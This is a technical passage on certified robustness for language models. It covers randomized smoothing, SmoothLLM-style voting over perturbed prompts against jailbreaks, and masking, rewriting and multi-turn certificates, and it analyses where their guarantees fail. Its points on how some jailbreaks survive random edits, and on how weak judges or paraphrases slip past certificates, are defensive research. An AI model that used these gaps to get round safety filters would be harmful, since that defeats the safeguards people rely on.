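These numbers are not comparable, because a step is defined differently in each row. The experimental setup can also affect the result more than the model does. In the ring experiment, the exponent varied by only about 0.05 across ten models, but changing the temperature and the number of neighbors moved it between 0.12 and 0.80. Vera Zúñiga also found an apparent phase transition that came from the ring itself. Ordinary generation never replaces a token, so a changed token always stays in the text.

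To measure an exponent for ordinary greedy decoding, researchers would first need a suitable definition. Farid's formula multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. In greedy decoding, a small change in the logits usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the derivative of that choice is zero except at a tie, where it does not exist.

The sudden separation that Jaca and colleagues observed doesn't require chaos. A small, steady difference between two runs would eventually change a token when two candidates were nearly tied. Their experiment with limited attention fits this explanation. When the model could attend only to a moderate number of recent tokens, the altered prompt moved out of range before any token had changed, and the texts never diverged. In a chaotic system, any difference remaining at that point would have kept growing.

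Varying the size of the perturbation could distinguish between the two explanations. If near ties alone cause the divergence, a perturbation ten times smaller should take about ten times as long to change a token. If differences grow exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, the smaller perturbation should take only about 23 tokens longer. Jaca and colleagues mostly used perturbations between 0.00025 and 0.0005, close to the rounding steps of their 16-bit calculations, so a fair test would need more precise arithmetic and a much wider range of sizes.

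## What safety certificates can promise near a decision boundary

A tester who can't predict when a model's output will change may still be able to prove that it won't change near a particular input. Such a proof is called a *certificate*. Some certificates give a distance within which the outcome stays the same, and others give an upper limit on how often an attack can succeed. A short proof shows that the certified distance must shrink to zero as the input approaches a decision boundary.

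### A chain of single-character edits

Suppose a model uses greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, so it always gives the same response to the same prompt, and every response counts as either a refusal or an answer. If the model refuses prompt P and answers prompt Q, then there are two prompts that differ by one character and get different outcomes. Deleting all of P's characters one at a time, then typing Q one character at a time, produces a chain of prompts that starts with a refusal and ends with an answer, so the outcome must change between two adjacent prompts in the chain.

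Therefore, nobody can certify that single edits never change the outcome, unless the model refuses everything or answers everything. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove the same step in *The Defense Trilemma* for any numerical score that starts below a threshold and ends at or above it, and they checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program.

The pair in this argument could be fragments of text that no user would send. But meaningful prompts that need different responses can also be only a few edits apart. In a request for access, changing "my email account" to "her email account" takes three character edits and should change the response from an answer to a refusal. If the model handles one of these requests correctly, a certificate that its behavior stays the same within three edits would guarantee a mistake on the other.

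At a temperature above zero, the refusal probability can change gradually along the chain of edits. If it falls from 99% to 1% over 50 edits, some edit must lower it by at least 1.96 percentage points, but no edit has to lower it by more. A rule that counts a prompt as refused when its refusal probability exceeds a fixed value, such as 50%, still has a sharp boundary at that value.

An individual prompt can have a certificate even though the whole model can't. If the nearest prompt with a different outcome is ten edits away, any change of up to nine edits is safe. This is hard to prove because the number of prompts to check grows rapidly with the number of edits. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a 100-character prompt has 9,900 neighbors that differ by one replacement, which a tester could check one by one, but about 7 × 10¹⁷ that differ by five.

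### Margin divided by steepness

For inputs that vary continuously, such as pixels or embeddings, a bound on the model's steepness can replace checking every neighbor. Let g(x) be the margin between the leading outcome and its closest rival at input x, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for this margin. After a change δ, the margin is at least

g(x) − L‖δ‖

If L is the steepest slope of the margin g anywhere, the margin stays positive for any input change δ shorter than g(x)/L, so the outcome can't change within that radius. If L is 10, a margin of 3 guarantees a radius of 0.3, and a margin of 0.02 guarantees only 0.002. At the boundary, the margin and the radius are both zero. Elsewhere, the true distance to the boundary may be much larger than the guaranteed radius, because the slope near x may be much smaller than L.

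*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) uses this bound to build a classifier that abstains unless the leading score is far enough ahead to guarantee that the label stays the same within a chosen radius of the input. A strip of inputs on which the classifier abstains therefore separates any two labels. For a chatbot, however, abstaining means refusing, so the strip moves the border between refusing and answering but doesn't remove it.

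Useful limits on L are hard to obtain for language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a model with 145 million parameters whose L stayed below 10 throughout training. Its accuracy on internet text was 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the proved limit on L to 10²⁶⁴. With a margin of 3, that limit guarantees a radius of only 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The true value of L is probably far smaller, but a certificate has to use the proved limit.

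### Adding noise and taking a vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid having to know how steep the model is. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs an image classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If the leading label has probability p under this noise, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

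R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16 when p is 0.99, 0.64 when p is 0.9 and only 0.06 when p is 0.55.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that would still give the leading label with probability p. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Shifting the picture by a distance d toward the boundary lowers the leading label's probability to

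Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 1 still leaves the leading label with 63% of the vote.

This also divides a margin by a slope. Φ⁻¹(p) acts as the margin, and after smoothing it can't change faster than 1/σ. This bound holds however steep the underlying model is, even at the boundary between lions and mountains in the image experiment, because the noise averages over the jump.

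Smoothing reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labeled 67% of pictures correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. A change of length 1 could alter one color value in one pixel by its full range, or each of 1,000 values by about 3% of its range.

A program can only estimate p by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph.

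The certificate applies only to the vote. If an operator runs the underlying classifier once on the original picture, nothing guarantees that a tiny change won't alter its label.

### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for characters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, use random edits instead, to protect language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Their system works in four steps:

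1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each.
2. The model responds to every copy.
3. A judging program labels each response as a successful jailbreak or not.
4. The system returns one of the responses that has the majority label.

Suppose each copy independently has probability α of a safe response. For an odd number N of copies, the vote is safe with probability

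Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs over every t greater than N/2, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

| Chance that one copy is safe | Vote of 11 copies | Vote of 101 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.367 | 0.16 |
| 0.55 | 0.633 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.988 | more than 0.999 |

Voting helps a great deal when most copies are safe, but it makes the result worse when fewer than half are. It also sharpens the boundary. Raising α, the probability that a copy is safe, from 0.45 to 0.55 makes an 11-copy vote 27 percentage points more likely to be safe. An 11-copy vote adds little protection when α is near one half, which is most likely for prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers without any change to the input.

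In tests on two older open models, the system reduced the success rate of one well-known attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It was less effective against an attack that uses ordinary language, reducing its success rate on GPT-4 by only about half.

The vote requires N responses instead of one, and the random edits reduce the number of useful answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

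### The assumption behind the first certificate

The formula for the vote is exact, but it doesn't provide α. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a jailbreak is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails completely once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. The value of α then follows from the chance that the random edits hit at least k of those characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k random replacements was approximately

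0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives 4.4% after six replacements and never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change. The first certificate required it to reach zero.

They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of the attacker's text have changed. One randomly edited copy is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε) times the probability that the edits change at least k of those characters.

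In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the attacker wrote 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and the system changes 24 characters at random in each copy. They assume that the attack succeeds at most 5% of the time (ε = 0.05) once at least six of the attacker's characters have changed (k = 6). The edits change that many 97.8% of the time, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, but their formula, which counts a tied vote among the copies as safe, gives a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000 for ten copies.

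That figure is too optimistic because the estimate of ε is an average over many prompts, while the vote requires the limit to hold for each prompt. Suppose that 5% of jailbreaks survive any random edits and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate after six changes is 5%, as the example requires, but all ten copies of a surviving jailbreak produce harmful responses, so the system would fail on about 1 jailbreak in 20. Measuring the success rate separately for each prompt would show how far the real distribution is from this extreme.

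### Hiding words, rewriting prompts and counting turns

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid randomly chosen tokens of the user's prompt instead of changing characters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to recognize harmful requests from the remaining tokens and took a vote over 100,000 random selections. When they kept 70% of the tokens, the success rate of one attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

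They also report certificates that cover several changed tokens, but their proof does not support these. Let ρ be the chance that a random selection contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the leading label's share of the vote to exceed the other label's by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof derives a stricter condition, a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ).

With 70% of tokens kept, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token. The stricter condition then requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1. The weaker condition fails, for example, for a model that refuses unless it sees one particular token. If an attacker replaces another token with that one, it appears in 70% of the selections, and a unanimous vote to refuse becomes a 70% vote to answer.

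The last column of the table applies the condition from the proof. MMLU, the general-knowledge test, measures how useful the model remains.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median number of changed tokens covered | Most the proof can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

A certificate of this kind is valid only if more than half of the selections miss every changed token. Each selection must therefore contain less than half of the prompt, and the model's accuracy falls as the selections get smaller. The measured drop in successful attacks doesn't depend on the proof, but it covers only the attacks that Cheng and colleagues tried.

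Rewriting a prompt may preserve more of its meaning than hiding parts of it. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) randomly alter characters or words in each copy of a prompt, then repair the copy, for instance by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing or translating. If the model answers most copies, the system responds to the original prompt. They argue that the model handles a repaired prompt more predictably than a garbled one, which should preserve more useful answers.

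Their theorem guarantees a refusal with probability 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

For 11 copies and a 95% guarantee, the bound requires each copy to have a probability of about 0.87. Lin and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but the exact formula for the vote requires only about 0.73.

It is harder to prove that an unknown attack meets either requirement. Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal probability rises by at least a fixed amount for each additional percent of the prompt that the system alters. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, and their argument requires a minimum. A jailbreak that survives both alteration and repair would break the assumption, and the theorem would then give no protection.

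Any guarantee weakens over a conversation because every turn is another chance to fail. A model that is safe with probability 0.95 on each turn, whatever happened before, is safe throughout ten turns with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To be safe throughout ten turns with probability 0.99, the model would need to be safe on each turn with probability of about 0.999.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on this multiplication. They sort the states of a conversation into four groups and estimate the worst-case probabilities that the conversation stays safe within a group and when moving to another. Conversations that rarely change groups then get a better bound. The table compares the results with simple multiplication and with the share of simulated attacks in which every turn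 was safe.

| Model and number of turns | Simple multiplication | Certified probability of staying safe | Safe in tests with small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 turns | 0.44 | 0.55 | 88% |
| GPT-4o, 10 turns | 0.20 | 0.32 | 73% |
| Vicuna, 5 turns | 0.22 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Vicuna, 10 turns | 0.05 | 0.08 | 40% |

The method audits a model before release, so it doesn't block useful answers. But with a guarantee of 0.32, up to 68% of ten-turn conversations could still contain a harmful response, and the guarantee covers only attackers who change at most five characters per message. Attacks that used ordinary conversation also stayed within the bounds in the tests, but there is no proof that other such attacks will.

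The certified values are estimates. The definition requires the worst case over all states and messages, whereas Liu and colleagues drew 100 samples per group. Even if all 100 responses are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a safe response is at least 0.97. Multiplying that bound over ten turns gives about 0.74. Random sampling may also miss the true worst case if the state that produces it is rare.

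### A constant label and a harmless response

All of these certificates concern labels. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label and does not show whether the current label is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label would have a certificate of unlimited size. A harmful request that the system wrongly treats as safe can also have a large certificate.

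For language models, the label usually comes from a judging program that is sometimes wrong. Robey and colleagues noticed that the model often replied to heavily altered prompts by saying that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several judging programs, including one used in the field's standard tests, count this harmless reply as a successful jailbreak. Counting a harmful reply as safe is more dangerous. A certificate based on counting refusals would miss hedged but harmful help, like that in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design tests.

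The choice of judge also changes the numbers. Liu and colleagues certified Llama 2 at 0.36 for five turns when they judged responses with a list of keywords, and at 0.33 when they used a neural classifier. Harm also depends on whether the response is accurate and what someone does with it, so neither figure is a probability of harm.

A certificate that measures distance in characters or tokens may also fail to cover paraphrases. A paraphrase can change most of the characters in a harmful request without changing its meaning, so a certificate that covers up to five edits would not apply to it. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about images, where a slight rotation can change many pixels. They worry that operators who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other safeguards.

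### Why certificates are still useful

A valid certificate holds against every attack within its range, including those nobody has invented yet. Ordinary tests can't provide this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later defeated many defenses that had done well in tests. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that partial protection is still an improvement, but they think the risk of false confidence outweighs it for now. That risk depends mainly on how developers describe a certificate, and they can reduce it by stating the type of change covered, the judge and the exact system the guarantee applies to.

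The lack of a certificate can also be a warning. Cullen and colleagues consider this the only reliable information an operator gets from current certificates. If noisy copies of an input disagree, the input is probably near a boundary, and the system can abstain or ask a person to check it. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000, so some abstentions result from taking too few samples.

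*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) shows that, in the setting it studies, robust classification is provably hard for a classifier that must always choose a label but possible for one that can answer "don't know". The paper's rule is to copy the label of the nearest training example, or abstain if that example is too far away. A stricter distance limit prevents more errors but causes more abstentions.

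Bhatt and colleagues examine defenses that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They score each prompt by how far the model's response departs from acceptable behavior, and count prompts below a threshold as safe. Suppose the rewriting is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Some prompt that scores exactly at the threshold has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so by continuity the rewriting must leave that prompt unchanged too. Its score stays at the threshold, so the defense can't make every response safe.

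Real prompts are discrete, so the theorem applies to a continuous idealization of them. It also doesn't cover safety training, output filters or systems that reject prompts outright. Bhatt and colleagues simulated rewriting on a map of 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of which were unsafe at first. None remained unsafe under a discontinuous rule that could move each prompt far enough toward safer ones.

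Since a model that both refuses and answers must have a boundary, Bhatt and colleagues recommend placing it where the responses on both sides are harmless. Their example is GPT-5 Mini, for which no prompt in their test scored above the threshold of 0.5. But when they lowered the threshold to 0.3, 7 of the 14 kinds of prompt they measured counted as unsafe. So whether the boundary is harmless depends on what a score of 0.5 means in practice, which someone has to judge by reading the responses.
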